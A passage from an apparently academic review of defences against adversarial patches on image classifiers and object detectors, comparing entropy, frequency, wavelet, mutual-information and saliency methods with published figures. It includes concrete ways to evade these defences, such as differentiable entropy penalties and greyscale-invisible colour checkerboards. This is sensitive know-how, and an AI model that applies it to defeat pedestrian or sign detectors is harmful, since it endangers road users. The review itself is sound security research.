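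An autoencoder trained this way might fail on a patch with an unfamiliar outline. Zheng and colleagues ran Jedi with its original weights against patches of several shapes and found no sign that it generally does. After the defence, average precision for detecting people was 63 percent with square patches, 69 percent with circular patches and 67 percent with dog-shaped patches. Each shape came from a different attack, so the comparison is rough.

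### How well Jedi finds ordinary patches

Before building the detector, Tarchoun and colleagues compared the entropy of 50×50 crops from photographs and from adversarial patches, some their own and some from other papers. The mean entropy of the patches was at least about 30 percent higher. However, entropy varied a lot among the photographs, and the most complicated ones overlapped in entropy with the patches.

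Jedi's detection rate (IoU above 0.5) was 87.2 percent for LaVAN on ImageNet and 90.7 percent for Brown's patch on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. It was 93.5 percent for a patch that hides people from an object detector, tested on CASIA, a set of indoor recordings of people walking. In the ImageNet and Pascal VOC tests, more than 80 percent of the masks had an IoU above 0.7.

The next table gives accuracy for the first two datasets and average precision for the other two, in percent. The ImageNet row is for Brown's patch, so it doesn't correspond to the detection rate for LaVAN. The last column is the share of the patch's damage that Jedi undid.

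| Dataset | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch and Jedi | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.1 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 72 |
| Pascal VOC | 72.2 | 26.9 | 66.4 | 87 |
| CASIA (indoors) | 91.5 | 39.6 | 88.2 | 94 |
| INRIA (outdoors) | 53.2 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 39 |

The two bottom rows involve the same task and the same kind of patch, but Jedi undid nearly all the damage indoors, in front of plain backgrounds, and less than half of it outdoors. Tarchoun and colleagues describe INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, as a high-entropy environment, which probably explains much of the gap.

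In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that Jedi lowered average precision for people from 92.7 to 87.9 percent on images without a patch, across 11 object detectors. On images with patches that hide people, Jedi raised it from 30.7 to 58.9 percent. Jedi took about 3.4 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

### Foliage, lettering and crowds

A false alarm requires an area of clean image that has high entropy and is compact enough to survive the deletion of scattered groups. Foliage meets both conditions because sunlit leaves, shaded leaves and gaps of sky fill a window with values from nearly the whole range, and a tree covers many neighbouring windows. Crowds have a similar effect when the people are small in the picture, since one window then contains several faces, coats and bags of different brightness. The autoencoder can worsen the problem by completing such an area into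 the shape of a patch.

Lettering is less likely to cause false alarms in Jedi than in a gradient detector. A window of black print on white paper, with ink on a fifth of its pixels, has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If camera noise spreads the ink and the paper evenly over eight grey values each, the entropy rises by 3 bits to 3.7, still well below the thresholds in the example above. Colourful posters and shop signs with pictures behind the words are more likely to trigger an alarm.

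Smooth shading can also trigger a false alarm. If a curved car door brightens by one grey level per pixel, a 50×50 window on it has an entropy of 5.6 bits, which is above the threshold for a low-entropy image.

Defences that use other statistics also make mistakes on some of the same scenes. *AntiStyler* (2026) describes a defence that looks for patches by their texture, as measured inside a neural network. It left most clean images unchanged, but the areas it did mask were mainly noisy textures such as vegetation and vibrant fabrics.

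*An information-theoretic perspective of physical adversarial patches* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) examined where Jedi and related defences fail. A large group of the failures had high entropy. A revised version, Adaptive Jedi, handles such outliers better and improved performance on challenging images by up to 9 percent.

### Does an effective patch need high entropy?

Tarchoun and colleagues argue that Jedi is robust because a universal patch has to fit a lot of information into a small area. They compare that area to a channel of limited capacity and suggest that the patch therefore needs high entropy. If they are right, an attacker can't lower the patch's entropy without weakening the attack.

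Jedi reports that when a patch was optimised with Brown's method from a uniform starting image, its entropy quickly rose above the average for photographs of the same size and came close to that of random noise.

But entropy would probably rise whether or not the attack required it. All the pixels start with the same value, each then changes by a different amount, and nothing in the objective restricts them to a small set of values. A series of random changes to each pixel would also spread the values out.

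High entropy isn't enough to make a patch work. In *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2025) put 100 patches of random noise and 100 plain grey ones on people in a test image. The noise had about as little effect on the object detector as the grey. Shuffling the pixels of a working patch would be another way to show this, since it leaves the entropy unchanged but should destroy the attack.

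It is harder to say whether an effective patch needs high entropy, because the entropy of pixel values is a poor measure of how much a patch can encode. A 50×50 grey patch that uses 32 grey values equally often has an entropy of 5 bits, which Jedi would probably let through. Its pixels can still be arranged in more than 2^12,000 ways, compared with 2^20,000 possible patches when all 256 values are available, so the limit removes only about two-fifths of the capacity in bits. Even a patch with equal numbers of black and white pixels, whose entropy is 1 bit, can take nearly 2^2,500 forms. The argument that high entropy is necessary works only if an effective patch needs most of the available capacity, and Tarchoun and colleagues don't estimate how much it needs.

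Some indirect evidence comes from Bayer and colleagues, who compressed a set of working patches and rebuilt them. With one method, each rebuilt patch was a weighted sum of a few shared component images, so a handful of weights determined all its pixels. The same group had earlier shown that such sums can attack an object detector. The rebuilt patches were much weaker than the originals even when they looked very similar, so fine detail does seem to matter. But this detail is in how the pixels are arranged, which value entropy does not measure.

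### The low-entropy attack

Tarchoun and colleagues had no proof of the argument, but they tested it directly, by optimising patches under an upper limit on entropy. Because entropy computed from counts has no usable derivative, they did not add it to the loss. Instead they interrupted the optimisation at regular intervals to check the patch. If its entropy was over the limit, a search reduced the number of colours:

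1. Pick several colour values at random.
2. For each one, make a copy of the patch in which the most similar colour already present replaces it.
3. Test how often each copy fools the model, and keep the best.
4. Repeat until the entropy is below the limit, then resume the optimisation.

They limited patch entropy to 7 and 5 bits on the Pascal VOC classification task. Jedi detected fewer of the lower-entropy patches and undid less of their damage, but the attack's success rate fell from 64 percent for an unrestricted patch to 8 percent for a low-entropy one. Raising the limit made the patch stronger but also easier for Jedi to detect.

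This shows that one attacker, using one search method, could not make a patch that was both strong and low in entropy. A better search could only raise the 8 percent, and this one seems weak. Each merger removes one colour, so a grey patch with 256 equally common values needs 224 mergers to get down to 32 values and 5 bits. Each merger is the best of a small random sample, chosen without regard to later ones. The optimisation steps between rounds of merging do not enforce the limit and move pixels off the shared values, so the next round has to undo part of their work.

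An attacker has better options. One is to fix a palette of 32 colours at the start and optimise only which colour each pixel takes. Another is to make the entropy differentiable with a soft histogram,

pᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ k(xₙ − i)

where N is the number of pixels, xₙ is the value of pixel n, and k is a narrow bump that spreads each pixel's weight over neighbouring grey values. When a pixel brightens slightly, some of its weight moves from one value to the next, so the entropy changes smoothly and the attacker can add it to the loss. The two limits also leave a wide gap. An attacker doesn't need 5 bits, only slightly less than the threshold, and a patch with 6 bits would be a more informative test than either.

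Later support for the result is weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues concluded in 2025 that adaptive attacks on Jedi don't work because suppressing a patch's entropy inherently weakens it. But according to their supplementary material, they repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers for Jedi and four other defences, so their conclusion about Jedi rests on the same colour-merging search.

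*Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) reports a similar result for different statistics. When the attacker had to match the mean and spread of each colour channel to those of clean image fragments, the patch lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78 to 67 percent. This fits the idea that making a patch look statistically ordinary makes it less effective. It doesn't test entropy, though, because pixel values with an ordinary mean and spread can still have very high entropy.

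### Attacks that leave entropy alone

Several later attacks did better against Jedi without trying to lower entropy. *DIFFender* (2023) applied BPDA and found that Jedi was robust to Brown's patch but did significantly worse against LaVAN. *DiffPAD* (2024), which also applied BPDA, found the same pattern. This fits the information argument if LaVAN was in its single-image form, since a patch that only has to work on one image might need less entropy. LaVAN could also simply have been the stronger attack.

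*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) provides clearer evidence, using patches that people can hardly see. Its method starts from the original pixels of one image and picks a spot that influences the model's prediction and already has a lot of texture. It changes all three colour channels of a pixel together, which preserves the base colour, and penalises changes that a viewer would notice. The patches covered 14 percent of the image and were designed to make the model label it "toaster".

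After Jedi had processed the images, these patches still succeeded 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for Brown's patch and 50.9 percent for LaVAN. Dutta and Zhang made them without regard to Jedi, so a dedicated attacker might do better. The patches probably survive because a lightly altered piece of textured scenery has about the same entropy as the scenery itself. A simpler attack that could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 levels reached 68.2 percent, which fits this explanation. The low-entropy attack tried to make the patch plain, but a patch may only need to be no more complicated than its surroundings. The 78.6 and 68.2 percent results both come from attacks that tailor the patch to a single image, so they are weaker evidence about stickers meant to work anywhere.

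Attackers can also weaken Jedi by using more than one patch. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) turned Jedi into an alarm that goes off if masking the suspicious area changes the model's answer. On equal numbers of clean and successfully attacked ImageNet images, the alarm was right 89 percent of the time with one patch, 83 percent with two and 80 percent with four. For patches that had failed to change the label, it was right only about half the time, because covering a harmless patch doesn't change the model's answer.

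Byrd Victorica and colleagues also counted high-entropy windows in 3,334 ImageNet images, with and without patches, at many cut-offs. The counts separated attacked images from clean ones at some cut-offs but not others. The researchers argue that any single cut-off is brittle, because an attacked image only has to look normal at that one value. They also optimised patches to evade their own detector, SpaNN, which examines activity inside the model. These patches lowered Jedi's detection rate too, by much more than Jedi's developers had reported for adaptive attacks. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the patches also became less effective and this version of Jedi can only catch patches that change the model's output.

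### Mutual information as an alternative

*PatchBlock* (2026) replaces entropy with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another:

I(X; Y) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y) log( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Here p(x, y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs at all. PatchBlock computes mutual information between colour channels inside a sliding window, on the grounds that patches often create abnormal correlations. In a grey area the red, green and blue values are always equal, so the mutual information between any two channels equals the entropy of either one. In noise with independent channels it is zero, even though each channel has almost 8 bits of entropy.

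Mutual information can therefore distinguish areas that Jedi scores the same. An attacker who only lowers the entropy of each channel won't necessarily evade it. But like Jedi's entropy measure, it ignores how pixels are arranged, so shuffling whole pixels within the window doesn't change it. *PatchBlock* reports resilience to strong patch attacks but acknowledges that adaptive attackers may reduce its margin.

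### The entropy of predictions

Some detectors use the word "entropy" for something else, the uncertainty of the model's answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image, run the classifier at each position and average the entropy of its predictions:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ( − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ )

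Here n is the number of positions and pᵢⱼ is the probability the classifier assigns to label j when the square is at position i. This quantity is called Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy. It can be high for a plain picture and low for a picture of static, because it depends on the pixels only through the classifier's predictions.

The idea is that an adversarial image sits close to the boundary between two labels, so covering almost any part of it changes the classifier's output. On CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was over 62 percent in most tests and reached 96.5 percent in the best. But the tests used attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which makes small changes all over the image, so the results don't show how well the method detects patches.

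Averaging the entropy over all positions of the square could easily miss a patch. Suppose the square has 100 positions and disturbs the patch in 5 of them. In those 5, the classifier splits its probability evenly between two labels, for an entropy of 1 bit. In the other 95, it assigns 99 percent probability to the wrong label, for about 0.11 bits with ten labels. The average is 0.15 bits, barely above the 0.11 of a clean image classified with the same confidence. Taking the highest value instead would preserve the signal, but that value would also be high for clean images in which the square covers the main object.

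Patches also differ from whole-image attacks when nothing covers the picture. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) builds on the observation that whole-image attacks tend to produce wrong answers with low prediction entropy. In its tests on small photographs, patches covering half the image did not share this property. The paper suggests this is because a patch has to work on many images and is not tailored to any one. Tarchoun and colleagues gave the same reason for expecting a patch's pixels to have high entropy.

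## Frequency content and regions unlike the rest of the image

The simplest way to use frequency against a patch is to filter rapid changes out of the whole image, which doesn't require locating the patch first. However, this protects a model only if the filtering severely degrades the image. Measuring frequency region by region works better, and a 2026 defence does this with wavelets. Other recent detectors look for regions that differ from the rest of the image, whatever their frequency content.

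### Why filtering the whole image is not enough

JPEG compression is a ready-made frequency filter. It separates brightness from colour, cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps. Steps are also generally larger for finer patterns, so faint fine detail rounds to zero.

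Naseer and colleagues also ran such filters against LaVAN patches in their 2018 tests of local gradient smoothing. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Filter | No patch | 42×42 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.4 | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 22.0 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.3 | 53.1 | 43.6 |
| Median filter, 3×3 | 70.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |

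Compression at quality 80 barely helped. At quality 10, it restored accuracy under the smaller patch to 53 percent but lowered accuracy on clean images by 15 points.

Patches are hard to remove with JPEG compression because they have high contrast. At quality 80, the standard JPEG table rounds the strength of the highest-frequency brightness pattern to a multiple of 40. A one-pixel checkerboard that varies brightness by only 2 grey levels in each direction has a strength of about 13 in that pattern, so it rounds to zero and disappears. A full black and white checkerboard has a strength of about 838, which rounds to 840, so it comes through almost unchanged. JPEG looked promising against attacks that change the whole image imperceptibly because those changes resemble the faint checkerboard.

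The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, did better because it removes isolated extreme pixels regardless of their contrast. But it helped little when the attacker used BPDA to prepare for the defence. The attack then succeeded 75 percent of the time against the median filter and 73 percent against JPEG at quality 30, compared with 88 percent with no defence.

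Later work supports this. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested a JPEG-based defence on an object detector under adaptive attack. Average precision for people was 52.6 percent with the defence and 55.5 percent without it. They explain that patches contain fairly large blocks of colour, which survive the removal of high frequencies.

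### From band energy to an alarm

A detector can leave the image as it is and only measure the frequencies. The Fourier transform of a window gives a strength |X(u, v)| for each wave with u cycles across the window and v cycles down it. The detector groups the waves into bands and computes each band's share of the energy. For the high band, with a cut-off c, the share is

r = Σ |X(u, v)|² over waves with √(u² + v²) > c, divided by Σ |X(u, v)|² over all waves

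The sums usually leave out the wave with u = v = 0, which represents the average brightness. The detector flags an image when r exceeds a value that clean images seldom reach. It can also pass several such numbers to a trained classifier. *FeatureLens* (2025), a detector for adversarial examples in general, computes the shares of energy in low, middle and high frequency bands. These shares are among its 51 features, 9 of which measure frequency.

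Another option is to weight all the frequencies in a single number. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, divides an image's total gradient energy by the sum of its squared pixel values:

T = Σ ‖∇x‖² / Σ x²

Taking the derivative of a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so T is roughly the average squared frequency in the image, weighted by energy. Corbino measured T on one photograph of peppers, using attacks that could change every pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels. A one-step attack raised T to 4.1 to 5.0 times its clean value, while a stronger 20-step attack raised it to only 1.9 to 2.2 times. A smooth wave pattern of the same amplitude left T within 1 percent of its clean value.

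Corbino's smooth pattern completes two cycles across 227 pixels. Random noise that shifts each pixel up or down by the pattern's maximum amount has about 2,600 times as much gradient energy.

The smooth pattern was a control and did not have to fool the classifier, but optimised smooth patterns can fool classifiers. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that the best ImageNet defences of the time were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models were. Corbino also expects that an attacker could bring T close to its clean value by accepting a lower success rate or larger pixel changes.

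Both of these results concern changes to the whole image. For patches, Zheng and colleagues compared frequency histograms in 2025. They found little difference in high-frequency content between naturalistic patches and others, although naturalistic patches evaded defences more often. High-frequency energy therefore does not explain which patches current defences miss.

### Wavelets that show where the energy is

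Zhang's team used a wavelet transform to locate the unusual frequencies as well as measure them. Their defence is called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD).

It uses the Haar wavelet, which works on blocks of 2×2 pixels. If the top row of a block has brightness a and b and the bottom row c and d, the transform computes

A = (a + b + c + d) / 2

D₁ = (b + d − a − c) / 2

D₂ = (c + d − a − b) / 2

D₃ = (a + d − b − c) / 2

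A is twice the block's average brightness. The other three numbers measure the change from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. Repeating this step on the grid of A values gives the changes across 4×4-pixel blocks, and repeating it on the resulting A values gives the changes across 8×8-pixel blocks.

ASD turns these numbers into a mask as follows:

1. Convert the image to greyscale, with brightness from 0 to 1, and compute three levels of the transform.
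2. Combine the three differences at each position into √(D₁² + D₂² + D₃²), and average this over a 3×3 neighbourhood.
3. Flag positions above 0.17 on the first level, 0.34 on the second and 0.68 on the third. The threshold doubles because each step also doubles the brightness values passed on to the next.
4. Enlarge the three masks to the size of the image and flag every pixel that appears in any of them.

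ASD blurs the flagged pixels and leaves the others unchanged, whereas a denoising filter would discard some of the wavelet values and rebuild the whole image from the rest.

The levels detect patterns of different sizes. A black and white checkerboard with squares 1 pixel wide scores 1 on the first level and 0 on the others. If the squares are 2 pixels wide and line up with the blocks, the checkerboard scores 0 on the first level and 2 on the second. Using only the first level lowered average precision under attack from 88.0 to 75.7 percent.

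Coarse levels can also flag the outline of a small or distant person, and blurring that outline may hide the person from the object detector. ASD therefore runs the object detector four times, using zero, one, two and three levels, and merges the resulting boxes. This takes 57 milliseconds per image instead of 23. Without merging, average precision under attack was 78.9 percent with three levels and 59.0 percent with five.

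Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the wavelet with a Fourier or a cosine transform. Average precision fell to 55.5 and 55.4 percent, the same as with no masking. They attribute the drop to the fact that both transforms are global and so contain no information about where a frequency occurs. The comparison shows that locating the energy helps, but wavelets may not be the only way to do it, because JPEG applies the cosine transform block by block and so keeps some information about location.

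### What the wavelet trace costs an attacker

Zhang and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks, using a patch that hides people from the object detector Faster R-CNN. The first attack computes derivatives through the blurring step. The second adds the squared wavelet differences to the loss. The third restricts the patch to a narrow brightness range of 0.415 to 0.585, or about 43 grey levels.

They protected two versions of the object detector, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which means that it learned from attacked images. Each pixel in those images had changed by at most 8 of 255 levels. The table gives average precision in percent. The last row shows how well a patch works when there is no wavelet mask to evade.

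| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives through the blur, ASD on | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Penalty on wavelet differences, ASD on | 71.9 | 88.0 |
| Narrow brightness range, ASD on | 58.8 | 92.7 |
| No ASD | 37.0 | 55.5 |

The narrow-range attack is a nearly ideal test of how useful the trace is. Zhang and colleagues prove that if pixel values stay within ±ε of a fixed value, the combined wavelet difference on level i is at most 2ⁱε. With ε = 0.085, the limits for levels 1 to 3 are 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68, which are ASD's thresholds. The interior of such a patch therefore cannot trigger the mask, although its border with the surrounding clothing might.

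With no defence, an unrestricted patch lowered the ordinary detector's average precision from 96 to 37 percent. The narrow-range patch still lowered it from 96 to 59 percent with ASD on. An attacker can therefore remove the wavelet trace completely and keep more than 60 percent of the patch's effect. Patterns that cover a whole garment lowered the ordinary detector's average precision further with ASD on, to 15.9 percent for a tiled texture and 4.7 percent for a camouflage pattern.

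Combining ASD with adversarial training makes up for much of this weakness. Average precision was 70.1 percent under the tiled texture and 54.6 percent under the camouflage, compared with 29.1 and 39.6 percent for adversarial training alone. On clean images the combination scored 96.1 percent, about the same as the undefended detector.

Zhang and colleagues argue that each part handles what the other misses, because small wavelet differences imply small pixel changes, which adversarial training handles. But their proof shows only that small pixel changes produce small wavelet differences, and the converse is false. A slow ramp can go from black to white over 24 pixels without exceeding any of the three thresholds. A patch can also use colour to evade ASD, which looks only at greyscale. Pure red and a green of level 130 both become grey level 76, so a checkerboard of these two colours scores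 zero on every level.

The attack that penalised wavelet differences could in principle find both kinds of patch, but average precision was still 88 percent, which is fairly good evidence for the combined defence. However, the attack used only one fixed penalty weight. A search over several weights, or one aimed at slow ramps or colour contrast, might lower average precision further.

The comparison with older defences is less reliable because the attacks on them differed in strength. On the ordinary detector, Jedi scored 64.4 percent against the same kind of patch, better than ASD's 58.8 percent. But the attack on Jedi used only the form of BPDA that treats the defence as the identity function when computing gradients. The attack on local gradient smoothing used true derivatives and reduced the score to 24.8 percent.

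### PAD: independence and image quality

ASD uses the same thresholds for a blank wall and a hedge. *PAD* (Patch-Agnostic Defense; Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each region with the rest of the same image. It relies on two properties that a patch should have whatever it looks like. The patch's content is unrelated to the scenery around it, and its image quality may differ because it comes from another source.

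PAD measures the first property with mutual information between neighbouring windows instead of colour channels. It slides a window over the image, pairs the window's pixels with those of the windows above, below, left and right, and averages the four mutual information values. The mutual information is zero if two windows are unrelated, and as high as it can be if, for example, the pixels in one are always 20 levels brighter than their partners in the other.

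To measure quality, PAD compresses the image again at several JPEG settings and records how much each pixel changes:

D(x, y) = average over colour channels of (pixel before − pixel after)²

Suppose the photograph was saved with a step of 10 for some cosine pattern, so that pattern's strengths are all multiples of 10. Compressing the photograph again with the same step leaves a strength of 40 unchanged. A patch pasted in later might have a strength of 43, which is rounded to 40. Only the patch changes, so the difference between the images before and after recompression shows where it is.

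PAD rescales both maps to the range 0 to 255, averages them with equal weight and keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the image. It then removes isolated specks and fills small holes. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines every distinct region in a picture, provides candidate shapes, and PAD blacks out each shape that has more than half its area in the high-scoring part of the image. The method requires no training on patches.

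One printable patch cut Faster R-CNN's average precision on the INRIA pedestrian photographs from 96 to 50 percent. PAD restored it to 85 percent, compared with 75 for local gradient smoothing and 61 for Jedi. PAD's masks covered at least half of the patch in 86 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for Jedi's. PAD had almost no effect on clean images. It selects the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels in every image, but in clean images these pixels are usually too scattered to remain after the later steps.

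Most of this performance probably comes from the quality map. Jing and colleagues tested each map alone with five patches on another object detector. The quality map gave higher average precision than mutual information for four patches, by 3 to 8 points, and practically the same for the fifth. Adding mutual information to the quality map raised average precision for two patches, made no difference for one and slightly lowered it for two.

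The quality difference comes from pasting, not from optimisation, so a harmless picture pasted into a photograph has it too. An attacker who can edit the file could remove most of it by compressing the whole image once after adding the patch, so that every region goes through the same rounding. The 2018 results suggest that this would weaken the attack only slightly, since at JPEG quality 80 a 42×42 LaVAN patch still left the classifier with only 18 percent accuracy.

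A printed patch is photographed by the same camera as the scene around it, so Jing and colleagues accept that the difference in quality may be weaker, and they expect mutual information to matter more. PAD still reduced the attack success rate to 2.27 percent on APRICOT, a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to make object detectors find objects that aren't there.

PAD did much worse when other researchers tested it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) ran it on five datasets, most of them street scenes taken for self-driving research, with patches that had not been optimised against it. PAD lowered the attack success rate by 3 to 6 percentage points on three datasets, but the rate rose on the other two, from 38.4 to 50.7 percent on KITTI and from 43.1 to 48.4 percent on A2D2. In high-resolution images, PAD often missed the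 patch or found only a small part of it, and it sometimes marked buildings behind pedestrians instead.

Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that PAD remained robust under the adaptive attack they tried, while a defence based on a trained segmentation network was easy to bypass.

### PatchBlock: the strangest blocks in an image

*PatchBlock* measures mutual information between neighbouring regions as well as between the colour channels discussed above. Its algorithm divides the image into overlapping blocks 50 pixels wide and compares each block with the ones next to it. This takes about 60 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 250 for comparing each block with the whole image.

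An isolation forest then picks out the unusual blocks. It repeatedly cuts the data in two at some value, and outliers tend to end up alone after few cuts. Suppose 99 blocks have values between 1 and 2, and one has a value of 5. A random first cut between 1 and 5 isolates the odd block three times out of four, while a block in the middle of the other 99 needs many more cuts. PatchBlock speeds this up by choosing cuts that leave two groups with well-separated averages and little spread within each. It treats the most unusual 1 percent of blocks as suspicious and simplifies them, keeping 85 to 90 percent of their information.

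Against Brown's patch on ImageNet, PatchBlock raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 0 to 77.9 percent, close to the 83.9 percent on images without a patch. For the older ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 3.0 to 68.7 percent. For person detection on INRIA, *PatchBlock* reports a rise from 14.28 to 92.86 percent. These figures match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test set may have been tiny.

PAD argues that a patch has unusually low mutual information with its surroundings, while PatchBlock reports abnormally high values in patches. However, PAD's published formulas would also favour high values, because they use mutual information itself as the heat value and then keep the hottest areas.

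This is probably because mutual information is hard to estimate from a small window. Two unrelated 50×50 blocks of pure noise each have an entropy of about 7.9 bits. Their 2,500 pairs of pixels are spread over 65,536 possible combinations, so nearly every pair is unique, and the estimated joint entropy is about 11.25 bits, close to the maximum for 2,500 samples. The estimated mutual information is 7.9 + 7.9 − 11.25, or roughly 4.6 bits, although the true value is zero. If the blocks have only eight grey values each, the error is about 0.01 bits.

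If either method estimates mutual information from raw counts like this, it partly measures entropy, which Jedi also uses. Lowering the patch's entropy would then weaken both kinds of detector. *PatchBlock* reports no adaptive attack that would test this.

### STRAP-ViT: outliers inside a vision transformer

STRAP-ViT looks for outliers after the model has begun to process the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, usually 16×16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) observed in *STRAP-ViT* that tokens overlapping an adversarial patch have higher entropy than others. But they based their detector on the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, because two tokens with the same entropy can still be very different.

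The method rescales each token's numbers into positive shares p that add up to 1. It compares them with a reference q, and the score is

s = √( H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2 )

The score is zero if p and q are identical. For a token with two channels, let the reference be (0.9, 0.1). A token with shares (0.1, 0.9) has the same entropy as the reference, 0.47 bits, but its score is 0.73. A token with shares (0.5, 0.5) has more than twice the entropy but a score of 0.38.

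The formula for q averages over a set of clean images at the same position, so the norm comes from outside the image being tested. Elsewhere, *STRAP-ViT* describes comparing each token with all the tokens instead. The defence then selects the two to eight highest-scoring tokens and scrambles them with a random combination of three transformations.

On ImageNet, a 40×40 version of Brown's patch reduced the transformer's accuracy to 3.6 percent, and STRAP-ViT restored it to 78.8 percent. On clean images the defence lowered accuracy only from 80.5 to 80.1 percent.

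Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that scrambling half of a patch is enough to make it ineffective, and give two tokens as an example. But two tokens cover 512 pixels, at most 32 percent of a 40×40 patch. Covering half takes at least four tokens, so either the best results used more than two or scrambling less than half is enough.

Some of the published figures are also unreliable. One accuracy is reported as 100.3 percent, and the results for an attack with two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different attack that uses a single patch. The main results for Brown's patch don't have these errors, but they need an independent check.

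In an adaptive test of STRAP-ViT, the attacker kept the patch's divergence below the highest value found in clean tokens and optimised the patch to survive the three transformations. Accuracy fell by no more than 15 percent from the clean baseline. This is encouraging but probably not the worst case. STRAP-ViT always scrambles the few tokens with the highest divergence, so it can still scramble a patch that scores just below the highest clean token. To avoid being scrambled, the patch must score below at least as many clean tokens as the defence scrambles, and the test didn't require that.

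### Matching the spectrum of the background

An attacker can also target the frequency trace directly by making the patch's spectrum resemble that of the surrounding image. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for traffic signs in *The Outline of Deception*. Their patch is a thin ring along the edge of the sign that covers less than 10 percent of the image on average. A neural network generates a separate ring for each image, so the patch is not universal.

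The loss combines the attack itself with penalties on colour and texture. One of the texture penalties compares magnitude spectra, meaning the strength of each wave without its position:

L = ‖A_patch − A_bg‖² + Σ max(0, A_patch − A_bg − 0.05)

Here A_patch is the magnitude spectrum of the ring, and A_bg is the magnitude spectrum of the original image in the ring area. The first term penalises any mismatch between the two. The second adds a penalty wherever the patch has noticeably more energy than the background, which is what a frequency detector would test for. The texture penalties take full effect only once the patch's average colour is close to that of its surroundings.

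The best attack success rates against four traffic-sign classifiers ranged from 80 to 92 percent. Signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from up to 1.5 metres away fooled one classifier 78 percent of the time. The attacked images had a structural similarity of 0.929 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

A strong attack can therefore include a spectrum penalty, but the experiments don't show how much the penalty achieved. Ji and colleagues did not run the attack without it, report how closely the final spectra matched, or test the patches against any detector or defence. The penalty may have removed most of the frequency trace or had little effect compared with the colour and smoothness terms.

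Matching the spectrum may constrain an attacker fairly little, because the magnitudes account for only about half of the numbers that describe an image. The penalty doesn't constrain the other half, the phases, which determine where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. But with the phases unconstrained, a ring can have the right total energy in every band and still concentrate the rapid changes in one spot, where a wavelet detector such as ASD could find them.

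## Dense clusters of influence: digital watermarking and SpaNN

A patch whose entropy and spectrum match the background still has to change the model's answer from a small area. *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) bases a defence on this. The defence is called digital watermarking because it treats the patch as a watermark that the attacker has stamped on the image. It uses a saliency map to find the patch. The pixels that influence the model most form a dense cluster around a patch, whereas in an ordinary photograph they lie further apart.

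In Hayes's tests, the defence repaired nearly all small targeted patches but far fewer untargeted ones, and an adaptive attack broke it in 2020. SpaNN, the 2025 detector by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, uses twenty saliency thresholds instead of one. It works well against several patches at once, but testing against adaptive attacks has been limited.

### From a saliency map to a mask

Hayes computes the map with guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain derivative. On its way back through a network, the derivative passes through many ReLU units. The plain derivative drops the signal at every unit whose input was negative when the network processed the image. An alternative method drops the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation does both. If z is a unit's input and R is the signal that reaches the unit from the output side, the unit passes back

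R if z > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0

For example, with z = 2 and R = −0.3, the plain derivative passes back −0.3, but guided backpropagation passes back 0. The resulting map has a value for each pixel and leaves out signals that count against the predicted label. Later detectors use other maps, such as Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

The defence then turns the map into a mask:

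1. Mark every pixel whose influence exceeds a threshold μ.
2. Grow the marked areas slightly (dilation), then shrink them again by the same amount (erosion). Narrow gaps fill up during the growth and stay filled, while the outer edges return to where they were.
3. Measure the area of each connected region and delete the regions smaller than a second threshold, φ.
4. Repeat step 2, then black out the remaining regions in the image.

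The third step makes this a test of density. On a 224×224 image, 1,000 marked pixels packed into a square form one region about 32 pixels wide, which can easily exceed φ. If the same pixels are spread evenly across the image, they lie about 7 pixels apart, and the defence deletes each one as a speck.

The method's published pseudocode seems to have the first threshold the wrong way round, and a footnote swaps the names of erosion and dilation.

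### Why weak attacks were harder to repair

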